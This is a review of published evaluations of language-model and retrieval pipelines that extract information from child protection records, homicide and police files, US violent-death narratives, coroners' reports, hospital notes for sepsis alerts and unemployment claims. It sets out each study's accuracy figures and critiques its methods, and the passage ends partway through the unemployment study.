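*Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2026) compared ten local models on five fields: substance use, opioids, domestic violence, gun safety and unstable housing. The models read the case text directly, with no search step. Several reached a reliability above 0.80 against expert coders, and larger models were not consistently better. Unstable housing was particularly difficult to identify because its signs range from the word "homeless" to passing references to frequent moves. The study is a conference abstract and gives no scores for individual fields.

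Perron and colleagues summarise a fuller paper by the same group, in which small models reached "almost perfect" agreement with human coders (conventionally a kappa above 0.80) on substance problems, opioids and firearms. Agreement on domestic violence was only "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). The researchers used one benchmark for all four fields, so this is fairly good evidence that some fields are harder than others.

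Stoll, Wehrli and Lätsch (2025) used a model to sort reports by type of maltreatment. Their study came out of *Algorithmic fairness in child protection decision-making*, a project that the Zurich University of Applied Sciences ran with the canton's youth office from 2022 to 2024. Lukmanjaya and colleagues report that the model did better than human reviewers by 10%. Perron and colleagues instead report that the model's performance exceeded the agreement between reviewers. As with VeriFact, that does not show that the model was more accurate than a careful person. Neither account mentions a search step.

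### Parental cooperation, with and without a search step

Only one group seems to have published a test of RAG on child protection files. In 2025 it used RAG to classify whether parents in Zurich had cooperated with the authorities. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026) compared that pipeline with reasoning models that read each report whole. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reports cover about two years each and average 1,300 words.

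Two experts labelled the mother and the father in 100 reports and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched theirs.

| Model | Input | Mothers | Fathers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, 123 billion parameters | Retrieved passages | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Whole report | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Whole report | 86 | 82 | 84 |
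| Qwen3, 235 billion | Whole report | 93 | 85 | 89 |

The largest Qwen3 model got 18 more of the 200 labels right than the RAG pipeline, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. But the two systems used different models, prompts and inputs, so the comparison can't show how much of the pipeline's lower accuracy came from retrieval. Running the same Qwen3 model on the retrieved passages, or Mistral on the whole reports, would have helped to separate these causes.

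The RAG pipeline's errors suggest that its search step was partly responsible for them. Stoll and colleagues found that the pipeline failed to reconcile contradictory evidence or to follow how cooperation changed over the reporting period. A parent who refuses all contact in spring and attends every meeting by autumn will look different depending on which passages the search returns. A five-page report fits easily into the context window of any of these models, so there was little need to search for passages.

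Model size mattered more here than in the Michigan benchmark, at least among the three Qwen3 models. Judging cooperation may take more reasoning than extracting the benchmark's fields. The largest model needed 192 gigabytes of graphics memory and 45 seconds per report, or about 375 hours for all 29,770 reports in the archive. Stoll and colleagues estimate that people would need 5,000 hours to read them.

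The 89% figure may not hold for the whole archive. At least half the sampled reports involved a parent labelled uncooperative, compared with 31% in the archive. The paper also counts the same five fathers both as uncooperative parents the model missed and as false alarms. Without knowing which is right, nobody can correct the archive's totals, which put lack of cooperation at 17.6% of cases for mothers and 18.8% for fathers.

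The researchers first used three labels: uncooperative, cooperative and no evidence. The largest model matched the experts' labels 78% of the time, and 89% after the researchers merged the last two. The experts had also found it hard to separate "cooperative" from "no evidence", because caseworkers record resistance but mention cooperation only occasionally. A blank in this field is therefore some evidence of cooperation, though weaker if the caseworker hardly met the father.

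ZHAW has been running another project with the canton since July 2025, in which experts compare tools that use language models and RAG.

### Matching case notes to a family's goals

The most detailed study of day-to-day case notes is *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, by university researchers and staff of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it kept some families' cases open longer than necessary. For each family, a caseworker writes a service plan with broad objectives, such as parents resolving conflict peacefully at home, and concrete activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. Later notes record calls, visits and appointments. The researchers wanted to know whether software could use those notes to track a family's progress through the plan.

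The study covered 52,748 notes and 1,213 service plans on 720 families, whose cases had lasted between 5 and 840 days. The researchers used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar embeddings, then worked with the agency's staff to sort the groups into 12 themes by hand. Nine themes, such as schooling and custody, appeared in notes, objectives and activities. The "support network" theme appeared only in the plans. In the notes, the same work appears as a call to a daycare centre or a referral to a parenting programme, so a keyword search that used the plan's wording would miss many of those notes.

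In the second step they ran Llama 3.1 8B locally to protect the families' privacy. There was no search step. The model received one activity and one note at a time, summarised the note, and answered yes or no to whether the summary showed progress or work on the activity. The test covered 6,031 notes from 100 families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. The first author labelled every note by hand and took the doubtful ones to two colleagues at the agency.

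| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model flagged | Relevant notes that it missed | Flagged notes that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% | 79% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% | 77% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% | 74% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% | 65% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures. The model missed about one relevant note in seven whatever the length of the case, so short and long cases differed in false alarms. The third group had the lowest kappa, but the share of flagged notes that were relevant fell steadily as cases got longer, to about two in three in the longest, because a smaller share of the notes in those cases had any bearing on the plan.

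The notes averaged about 250 words, so length was not the problem. Some errors came from professional language. "Safety plan" and "support system" have specific meanings in child welfare, but the model flagged any note about safety or support in general. It also missed a note about a woman in hospital because it did not connect the hospital's acronym, or the term "Form 1", with mental health treatment.

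Other errors occurred because the researchers had replaced every name with a generic label to protect the families' privacy. When an activity required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted a note in which anybody did it. The human reader could usually tell who was meant from pronouns and context.

The plans also went out of date. In one example, a parent's planned activity was to improve contact with a child, but the parent was then put under house arrest and could not visit. The notes turned to courts and custody while the plan still described the earlier goal. In the longest cases, the share of notes relevant to the plan dropped in the second half and rose only briefly when the caseworker wrote a new plan.

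Even the agency's staff were unsure how to label some notes. One activity was for the agency to involve separated parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker ended up as an unwilling mediator, arranging the children's visits between the parents. The agency's staff on the research team said management might call those notes irrelevant because mediating is not the caseworker's job. But caseworkers often build trust by doing things outside their official duties, which would make the notes relevant.

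One person labelled most of the notes, so the study has no kappa between two humans. A kappa of 0.40 to 0.60 is low, but we don't know how much higher a second caseworker would have scored. A stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B would probably interpret "Form 1" correctly, but there would still be no agreed answer about the mediator.

### The same judgement as a search step

Deciding whether a note is relevant to a goal is the same kind of judgement a search step makes when it decides whether each chunk in a file is relevant to a query. The Canadian model had an easier job than an embedding search in one respect, because it read each note in full alongside the goal, as a cross-encoder does.

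If an agency had used this model to filter notes in the longest cases, it would have kept 60% of them. About a third of the kept notes would have been irrelevant, and the filter would have discarded 13% of all relevant notes. The researchers suggest in a footnote that RAG might help by supplying knowledge of the field. Such reference retrieval could explain "safety plan" to the model but would not find the relevant notes.

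Progress, like a count, would be a difficult field to extract by retrieval. The 25 longest cases had about 124 notes each, and the human reader found about 56 per case relevant, far more than a top-5 search can return.

*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) used the same model to label 37,201 notes on 583 families at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, then calculated risk scores from the labels. Each family's score was the share of its notes that did not show progress towards its goals. The average score was 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for those served by outer-city teams.

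The model's errors can shift such scores by more than that gap. If exactly half the notes for each of two families show progress, both families should score 0.50. With the error rates in the table above, a family whose case has lasted up to 145 days would score about 0.44, and one whose case has lasted 233 to 387 days would score about 0.34. The second family would look safer only because its case had lasted longer. If case lengths differ between the two parts of the city, errors in the model's labels could account for some of the 0.058 gap.

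Moon and colleagues instead used the scores to test a result about rationing. When an agency can help only a few families, a ranking with random errors still selects some from the lower-scoring group, and a more precise ranking selects fewer. In their model, the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection is roughly t × ρ × Δ, where t is the cutoff score, ρ the precision of the ranking and Δ the gap between the groups. Adding random noise to the Toronto scores narrowed the difference between the areas, as predicted. But the experiment treats the original scores as fully precise, so it provides little evidence about whether they measure risk.

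### Why naming is easier than judging

A coder can fill in some fields from a single sentence, such as "Tested positive for methamphetamine." Coding progress requires knowing the family's goals, what happened the year before and what a social worker would normally do, and it can also depend on notes that mention no goal. Risk is even harder to code because it concerns a future event, and no sentence in the file can state whether that event will happen.

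The studies used different models and measures, so they do not show on their own how much of the difference comes from the field being extracted. The Michigan results are the clearest evidence that the field matters, because agreement was lower for domestic violence than for substances within one benchmark. In Zurich, the largest model reached a kappa of 0.76 on cooperation, which suggests that a strong model can handle some judgements if people can agree on the answer and the model reads the whole report.

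### Whose account the file gives

A model can extract only what a caseworker chose to write, and some of that is second-hand. Perron and colleagues give the example of a neighbour's concern about "possible drug use in the home", about which an expert and a model could reasonably disagree. Since 2008, Zurich's reports have had a section for the views of the child and the parents, but the social worker writes that section too. Lukmanjaya and colleagues note that caseworkers vary widely in which events they record and how they describe them, and that interpreting records on Indigenous families requires help from people in those communities.

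Case records can cover mothers and fathers unevenly. Stoll and colleagues cite research that professionals contact mothers earlier and more often, learn about fathers indirectly, and tend to describe fathers as either cooperative or not. Their prompt may have added to the problem by requiring the model to apply statements about "the parents" to both, so a father could be labelled uncooperative because of something his former partner did.

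Stoll and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy for fathers mainly to this thin documentation, since their two experts also agreed less often about fathers. That is plausible, but the experts' agreement was 85% for fathers and 87% for mothers, too small a difference to establish much on 100 reports. The smallest model was slightly more accurate for fathers than for mothers. Stoll and colleagues also warn against reading their totals as the true rate of uncooperative parents, and this warning applies to any count from such files.

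### Whether case notes can become fields

Supporters of extraction argue that agencies already hold the evidence they need but cannot use it. Lukmanjaya and colleagues call these narratives a rarely used source on injuries, treatment needs and less common forms of abuse, such as coercive control, which official statistics leave out. Perron and colleagues point out that a pipeline can process years of old reports without requiring caseworkers to fill in another form. An agency could then check whether its services match the drugs that families in a region use. Zurich's social workers record cooperation only in prose, so there is no other source for it.

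The researchers who worked with the Canadian agency object that the meaning of a note depends on training and on the family's circumstances. They think the difficulty comes from uncertainty in the work itself, not from caseworkers being subjective, and that caseworkers deal with this uncertainty by discussing cases with colleagues and supervisors under the agency's rules. A yes-or-no label leaves out that discussion. The researchers also fear that governments short of money will use such tools to control who gets help and to justify further cuts.

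The two sides agree on more than this suggests. The agency's staff saw value in tools that surface themes and show when a family's notes diverge from its plan, since that could prompt a caseworker to revise the plan. Lukmanjaya and colleagues warn that misclassified abuse could lead to unnecessary family separation, and insist that people make the final decision. The two sides disagree mainly over fields such as "progress" and "cooperation", where a value looks like a fact about the family but records one reader's judgement. For those fields, it seems safer to extract the dated events behind the judgement, such as missed appointments and completed referrals, and let a caseworker interpret them.

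Lukmanjaya and colleagues propose seven steps for any project that applies language models to these files:

1. Set up governance with the child protection department, ethics committees and, where relevant, Indigenous representatives.
2. Vet the researchers, including a check that they may work with children, and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.
3. Remove names, addresses and dates of birth.
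4. Give access on the agency's premises, with a log of every document that someone opens or changes.
5. Test simple methods first, such as keyword rules.
6. Run the language model on the full collection, offline.
7. Have two or three experts check a random sample and measure their agreement.

The framework is a proposal that still needs evaluation. In the Canadian study, removing names left the model unable to tell who had done what. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "mother" or "maternal aunt", would keep most of the privacy protection and much of the meaning. Testing simple methods first would also have been useful for the substance categories. A keyword list might find "heroin" and "methamphetamine" almost as well as a language model, but Perron and colleagues used one only to help look for missed cases.

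The expert check needs the most thought for fields that involve judgement. If all the experts are managers, they may agree about the reluctant mediator but disagree with the caseworkers whose notes they are labelling. Including both groups as experts would probably lower the kappa, but it would show the agency which fields its staff interpret differently.

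## Validation studies on death investigations and police case files

Like child protection files, police and coroners' files hold statements from several people, some of whom may be lying, and officials may add to them for decades. Researchers in Norway and New Orleans built pipelines that search such files. Researchers studying violent deaths in the United States instead gave models short narratives that health workers had already written from the files, and one pipeline looked up coding rules in a manual. British researchers gave a model whole coroners' reports and used no search.

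### Two Norwegian homicide files

Skipanes, Jørgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Criminal Investigation Analysis with Summarization and Memory-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the KriRAG system on the files of two real homicides, which held 3,729 PDFs and about 13,000 pages. Investigators had already worked through both files by hand, writing 26 questions and marking the sentences that answered them. The researchers had to work offline on the police network, and the largest model their hardware could run was Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024.

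KriRAG embeds every sentence separately and retrieves the 100 sentences closest to a question. It then gives the model the full documents containing those sentences, one after another. For each document, the model writes a summary and a relevance score from 0 to 3, and updates a running summary that the researchers call its memory. The model writes the final answer from these memories.

The paper gives example search results for several questions. The table compares the documents KriRAG retrieved with those the investigators had marked, first for all the retrieved documents and then for only those the model scored 3.

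| Question | Precision, all | Recall, all | Precision, score 3 | Recall, score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blue van | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Who was at a certain place on a certain day | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Who knew that a person was not due at an event | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A person's character and social circle | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Rumours about what happened | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
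| The cause of death | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| One person's part in the murder | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On these questions, the search missed between a third and two thirds of the marked documents. Keeping only the top-scored documents greatly increased the share of results that were marked, but usually left out even more of the marked documents.

An investigator then read 518 of the model's outputs on single documents and judged its reasoning about relevance sound in 97.5% of them. For the homicide files, the investigator read only outputs with a score of 3. It seems odd that nearly all of these were relevant when investigators had marked at most half of the top-scored documents in the table. The original investigators may have marked only as many documents as they needed, or the reviewer may have accepted any document with some bearing on the question.

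The reviewer also found 117 errors in the 518 outputs, which the paper reports as 77.5% accuracy. In 89 cases the model had made up at least one detail, such as a knife in a stabbing that the document didn't mention. It also misread dates as times of day and mistook another document for an autopsy report. The two homicide files produced about 18 reviewed outputs per question. If each output had an independent 23% chance of containing an error, 99% of questions would have had at least one output with an error.

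The memory carried some of these errors forward, and 22 of KriRAG's 33 final answers contained a made-up detail. For the two homicides, 2 of the 26 answers were very similar to the investigators' own, 10 overlapped in part, and 14 clearly differed. KriRAG did better on a small public case of 586 sentences, where 3 of 4 answers were very similar.

Many of the answers were also too vague to use, such as "several people had debt during different periods". When a suspect's alibi conflicted with the evidence, KriRAG treated both as equally reliable. Skipanes and colleagues suggest labelling who said what and checking names and events in the output against the documents. A newer model would probably make up fewer details, but it would not recover the marked documents that the embedding search missed, because the search runs before the model reads anything.

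### Police officers' names in New Orleans

Innocence Project New Orleans, which works to free wrongly convicted people, wants to know which police officers appear in wrongful convictions, and in what roles. *Innocence Discovery Lab* (Ibrahim, Dao and Shah, 2024) describes how the organisation is working with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit, to build an index of officers from more than 300,000 scanned pages. The project will match the names against a Louisiana database of over 40,000 allegations of police misconduct.

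An image classifier first uses thumbnails of the pages to pick out police reports, court transcripts and witness testimony. A language model then writes an invented passage that could answer the question about officers. The program retrieves the 20 chunks whose embeddings are closest to that passage, since an invented answer may resemble the file's wording more than a question does. GPT-4 lists each officer's name, role and context from the chunks, and another program merges duplicate names.

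Ibrahim and Shah's *Using large language models for structured information extraction* compares this pipeline with a simple text pattern that looks for a title such as "Detective" followed by a name. The GPT-4 row gives the setting that scored best when recall counted twice as much as precision.

| Method | Police reports: precision | Police reports: recall | Transcripts: precision | Transcripts: recall |
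|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title followed by a name | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Search and GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The pipeline clearly finds more names than the pattern, but the experiment is poor evidence about which settings to use. Each test on police reports covered five files, yet the number of names to find ranged from 62 to 125, so the researchers evidently used different files for different settings. In the three pairs of runs that differ only in whether they used the invented passage, it raised the score once and lowered it twice, yet the researchers conclude that it consistently helped. The chunk size is also uncertain, because it is described as 500 tokens in one account and 500 words in the other, while the published code uses a splitter that counts characters by default.

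By October 2024, models could take in much longer documents at lower prices. Ibrahim and Passmore, in *Improving LLM-driven information extraction*, therefore reconsidered the search step. They tested several ways of reading 19 documents that named about 230 officers, and ranked pages by how many names of people and things a program found on them. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| What the model received | Precision | Recall |
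|---|---|---|
| The whole document in one prompt | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| The quarter of pages with the most names, one at a time | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| The half with the most names | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| The three quarters with the most names | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Every page, one at a time | 0.49 | 0.93 |

Listing every officer is a "find all" question, and the model missed half the names when it answered in one go. Reading page by page fixed most of this. With this method, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku had a recall of 0.91 and processed a 227-page transcript for 12 cents. Newer models would probably do better on whole documents. The researchers did not rerun their original chunk search on the 19 documents, so how it would have compared is unknown.

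The precision figures are probably too low. In one case the model listed the victim's father, with his role given as "Not a law enforcement officer", and he was scored as a false alarm. Filtering by role would remove such names. The list of correct names is also questionable, because HRDAG built it with text patterns, and its earlier pattern had found only about half of the officers. If the new patterns also missed officers, some of the "false alarms" were officers.

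HRDAG (2024) looked more closely at two documents. Four models found between 88% and 97% of the 32 names in a blurry, mostly typed court exhibit of 185 pages. The same models found only 27% to 45% of the 11 names in a neatly handwritten, five-page police report from 1988.

The scanning software seems to have caused much of the difference. It read the form on the report's first page roughly from the bottom right upwards, which separated the names in the "Other Officers" box from their heading. The model therefore received surnames and badge numbers with little to show that these people were police. Five of the seven names that most models missed appeared only in that box. This is a case of missing context that arose before any chunking or search.

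Scanning also garbled names, for example turning "Gremillion" into "Cremmillion". A program could accept near matches, but a loose rule might merge James Dupuis and James Ducos, two crime lab photographers named in the same exhibit. In an index of officers linked to wrongful convictions, that mistake could attach one man's record to another man. HRDAG's *How Structuring Data Unburies Critical Louisiana Police Misconduct Data* (2025) reports that the team had by then processed the exoneration files so that it could merge them with the misconduct database.

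### Coding rules for violent deaths

For the CDC's violent death reporting system, state health workers read the coroner's and police reports on each death, fill in the coded fields, and write a short narrative from each source. *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework* searches these narratives, although they are so much shorter than a case file that they hardly need searching.

In that 2025 study, which used data on 267,804 suicides, the step that fills in the field receives only the sentences that a model has verified as relevant. That step decides whether a problem occurred in the two weeks before the death. An event and its date can be in separate sentences, so even this small search can lose context.

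In *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction*, Martin, Feng and Peng (2026) gave the model each narrative, cut off at 3,500 characters, and varied how much of the coding manual came with it. The short prompt only names the circumstance, while the long prompt adds the manual's definition, guidance and examples of when to code "yes" and "no". Adding the manual text this way is the simplest form of reference retrieval, because the program looks up each rule by name and cannot fetch the wrong one.

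To choose between them, the researchers devised a Complexity Score, which adds up points for the manual's examples of when to code "no". They reasoned that a model needs the full rule when these examples sound like a "yes".

| Type of "no" example | Illustration | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like a "yes", followed by "but" | "Argued constantly but no specific incident" | +3 |
| Sounds like a "yes" | "Victim had financial difficulties" | +2 |
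| Sends the coder to another category | Code partner conflicts elsewhere | +1 |
| Plain absence | "No financial difficulties" | −1 |

The program identifies what sounds like a "yes" using a list of 11 words, including "had", "argued" and "moved". If a circumstance scores above 2, the model receives the full rule. For example, a circumstance with one example of the first type and one plain absence scores 2, so the model receives the short prompt.

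Martin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 25 circumstances that require some inference. They compared it with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they trained on 191,696 narratives. These are the F1 scores for nine of the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Positive cases in training | Complexity Score | RoBERTa | GPT-5.2, name only | GPT-5.2, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household substance abuse | 18 | 3 | – | 0.31 | 0.81 |
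| Abuse or neglect | 182 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Caregiver burden | 322 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Living situation change | 402 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Other addiction | 1,368 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Disaster exposure | 1,787 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Family relationship problem | 15,726 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Physical health problem | 37,582 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Depressed mood | 61,249 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

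The full rule helped most where the manual defines a term differently from everyday usage. "Household substance abuse" applies only if the victim was a child and someone else in the same home used the substance, but GPT-5.2 tended to apply it to any mention of drugs or alcohol. The full rule lowered the score for other addictions and caregiver burden. Martin and colleagues think the model took the manual's examples too literally and rejected valid cases that did not resemble them.

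Averaged over all 25 circumstances, the short prompt scored 0.855, the full rule 0.883, and choosing between them by Complexity Score 0.893, one point more than always giving the full rule. Household substance abuse, which had the least certain result, accounts for 2.0 of the 2.8 points that the full rule added. On the ten circumstances that the Complexity Score picked for the full rule, the average gain was 9.5 points, or about 5 without household substance abuse. The researchers tested the Complexity Score's word list only on this manual, so it may suit other manuals less well.

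GPT-5.2 with the chosen prompt did better than RoBERTa on all 15 circumstances with fewer than 5,000 positive training cases, counting one for which there was too little data to test RoBERTa. RoBERTa did better on 4 of the 10 circumstances with at least 5,000. The researchers recommend using language models for rare circumstances and trained classifiers for common ones.

Their test makes rare circumstances look easier to detect than they are, because it generally used 100 positive and 100 negative narratives for each. Coders marked caregiver burden in only 322 of the 191,696 training narratives. An F1 of 0.954 on a balanced test corresponds to 4.6 errors per 100 narratives if the errors fall evenly on both groups. At that rate, GPT-5.2 would find 307 of the 322 cases in the training set and wrongly flag about 8,800 other narratives, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

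In *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives*, Parker (2025) tested a small trained classifier, distilBERT, on gun homicides in their real proportions, so its F1 scores are not comparable with those of Martin and colleagues. With 1,500 labelled narratives and common abbreviations spelled out, distilBERT reached an F1 of 0.86 for police shootings, 0.75 for shootings at the victim's home, 0.64 for those in which others were wounded and 0.62 for drive-by shootings.

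Only about 88 of those 1,500 narratives would have described a police shooting, fewer than the 182 cases of abuse or neglect from which RoBERTa learned almost nothing. But narratives usually state explicitly that an officer fired, and police shootings made up 6% of Parker's data, compared with 0.1% for abuse or neglect. The number of positive examples alone therefore does not reliably predict whether a classifier will work.

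Parker also found that performance differed between groups. With 2,000 training narratives, the F1 for police shootings was 0.84 for male victims and 0.67 for female victims. Police shootings made up 6.7% of cases with male victims and 1.5% of cases with female victims, and F1 falls as a category becomes rarer even when the error rates are equal. Parker concludes that neither rarity nor narrative length alone explains the gaps.

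### Finding more cases than the official count

Coroners in England and Wales must write a Prevention of Future Deaths report when they think an organisation could act to prevent similar deaths. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reviewed these reports by hand and found 37 about child suicides between January 2015 and November 2023. Sharland, Wallace and colleagues (2025) later published the review in a journal as *A thematic analysis of Prevention of Future Death reports for children*.

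Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, gave GPT-4.1 the full text of all 4,249 reports from July 2013 to November 2023. It flagged 72 as child suicides, and the analysis took just over eight minutes. Ten of the 72 were from before 2015, so the fair comparison is 62 against 37.

The two counts could differ for several reasons. About 70% of the reports on the judiciary's website have no category tag, and the ONS review relied on the tags for "suicide" and "child death", according to Osian and colleagues. The model read every report and could infer a child's age from clues such as "Year 10" at school. It may also have flagged deaths that were not child suicides. ONS did not publish its list of reports, so outside researchers cannot check which cases appear in only one count.

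Three psychiatrists judged 144 reports without seeing the model's answers, 72 that it had flagged and 72 that it had not. They agreed with the model on 91% (kappa 0.82). That leaves about 13 disagreements, and the paper does not report how many were false alarms and how many were misses. Even if all 13 were false alarms from the ONS period, 49 real cases would remain, 12 more than ONS found.

The sample is much weaker evidence about how many cases the model missed. The model flagged nothing in 4,177 reports, and the psychiatrists read 72 of those. If the 72 were a random sample, each missed case among them would represent about 58 in the whole collection. The psychiatrists also checked only whether a report concerned a child suicide, not the model's coding of 23 themes, such as poor risk assessment.

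If Osian and colleagues had scored the model against the ONS list, at least 25 of its 62 flags would have counted as false alarms, for a precision of at most 60%. Scored against the psychiatrists, the same answers had a precision of at least 82% over all 72 flags. When the people who made a reference searched by tags or stopped once they had enough, low precision can mean that the system found what they missed.

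### Wrong labels and missing facts

Martin and colleagues read some of the cases in which their models disagreed with the human codes. One narrative was coded for childhood abuse but described an adult's dispute with her mother over money. Another was coded for eviction but did not mention housing. All five models had answered "no" to both, and the researchers suggest using cases where every model disagrees with the human code to find coding mistakes.

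Models can also agree on a wrong label. In one narrative, a man "confronted" his girlfriend about getting help for her addiction, and the two planned to ask her employer for support. Every model coded this as an argument, but the human coder did not. Agreement among models is a good reason for a person to reread a case, but it does not justify having a program overwrite the human coder's label.

Some apparent coding mistakes may be correct readings of the narratives. The health workers who fill in the fields have the coroner's and police reports, while the models receive only the narratives. A worker may have read about childhood abuse in a report and left it out of the narrative. A model that answers "no" would then be wrong about the person because the information was missing from its input, and improving the model would not fix this.

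The "no" codes are even less reliable. Parker notes that many fields combine "no", "not available" and "unknown" in one value, and chose outcomes that avoid this problem. A classifier trained on the combined value learns to treat missing information as a "no", and a test against the same codes counts that mistake as correct.

Missing information is common and uneven. *Measuring Narrative Complexity Among Suicide Deaths* (2025) analysed 300,323 suicides after excluding 39,469 whose circumstances were unknown, many of which had little informative text. About one in five of the analysed deaths had no police narrative. The narratives averaged about 137 words, and those about Black people were shorter and simpler in structure than those about white people, even after adjustment for the number of recent crises, the number of drugs involved and other details of the death. Length is only a rough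 proxy for content, but a short narrative has less room for the facts that a system is meant to extract.

Parker's figures on gun homicides also support this. Health workers had recorded known circumstances for 71% of Black victims and 83% of white victims. If a quarter of the killings in both groups followed an argument, and the narrative mentioned it whenever the circumstances were known, a perfect extraction system would report arguments in 18% of the killings of Black victims and 21% of those of white victims, even though the true rate was the same.

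Restricting the count to deaths with known circumstances would give the right answer in this example, but in real data it works only if the unexplained deaths resemble the explained ones, which is doubtful for unsolved homicides. Coroners' reports have a similar gap, because coroners do not have to record the age of the person who died. If a report contains no age and no clue to it, neither ONS nor GPT-4.1 can identify the death as a child's.

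## Observations of systems in use, and what human checking catches

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers ran stored files through a pipeline and compared its output with answers that people had written in advance. In a working hospital, notes may be half finished when the system reads them, and staff may act on its output, correct it or ignore it. Few organisations have published measurements from such settings, and several of the best-documented systems have no search step.

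### A sepsis alert that searches the notes

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for predicting it up to four hours ahead in two emergency departments in San Diego. An older model, COMPOSER, calculates a risk score every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. It is prone to false alarms, especially at middling scores.

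The new system sends an alert at once if the score is above 0.75 and does nothing if it is below 0.5. Between the two, it consults the patient's notes in four steps:

1. A program cuts all the notes since admission into chunks of 1,000 tokens. For each of about 50 signs, such as fever or low urine output, an embedding search returns the five closest chunks.
2. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, reads the five chunks and answers yes or no, with a short reason. It does this three times and the majority answer counts.
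3. A calculator uses the signs that the model found to rank 19 conditions, which are severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure and influenza.
4. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model also answered "yes" to "suspicion of bacterial infection".

The calculator uses Bayes' rule. For a condition D and the signs found, CS₁ to CS_M,

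$$P(D\mid CS)=\frac{P(D)\,\prod_{i=1}^{M}P(CS_i=1\mid D)}{P(CS)}$$

Each sign multiplies a condition's score by how often the sign occurs with that condition. If low urine output were eight times as common in sepsis as in influenza, one mistaken "yes" for it would make sepsis look eight times more likely relative to influenza.

Shashikumar and colleagues first ran the system on stored records from late 2023, then on live data from 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024.

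| Method | Stored records: recall | Stored records: precision | Live data: recall | Live data: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| Mixtral asked directly whether the patient has sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | – | – |
| Full system | 72.1% | 52.9% | 70.8% | 58.2% |

In the live period, COMPOSER and the full system each caught about 98 of the 139 patients with sepsis, but the full system raised about 70 false alarms, compared with about 290 for COMPOSER. Asking the model for the diagnosis worked much worse than asking it about signs and using a formula to make the diagnosis.

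Two counting choices make these figures look better than they otherwise would. The system sends an alert if sepsis ranks anywhere in the top five, but the researchers counted a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who did not have it. They also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so a patient with sepsis whose score never exceeded 0.5 was not counted as a miss.

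The version of COMPOSER that reads notes ran live in silent mode, so no nurse received its alerts. Deaths from sepsis fell by 17% after the hospital deployed the older version, but there is no such evidence for the newer one.

The study gives no error rate for the extraction step. For a patient in the middle range, a "no" to the question about bacterial infection blocks the alert, however high sepsis ranks. If the search misses the one line in which a doctor mentions a possible infection, that patient gets no alert. Running the model three times and taking the majority answer reduces random misreadings, but it doesn't recover a missed line, because the search should return the same five chunks each time. If the model misread a passage 10% of the time, independently on each run, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time.

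Two physicians from the research team reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms. They agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired, but in the paper's abstract this became 62% who "had bacterial infections". In 18 charts, neither physician found a suspected bacterial infection. If those 18 alerts came from the middle range of scores, Mixtral answered "yes" where both physicians would have said "no". Some may have come from scores above 0.75, which trigger an alert without using the notes. The paper does not separate the two groups.

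### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

When someone claims unemployment benefit in Colorado, an adjudicator has to establish why the job ended, and sends follow-up questions to the claimant and the employer if they disagree. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the researchers built for this step with the state's labour department. One model reads the claim and the employer's reply and lists points to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks from the list, and a second model drafts the questions. Both are versions of Llama 3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned on the agency's past cases and ran on the agency's own systems. The tool has no search step, since it reads only the initial claim materials.

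Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and produced 788 drafts. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

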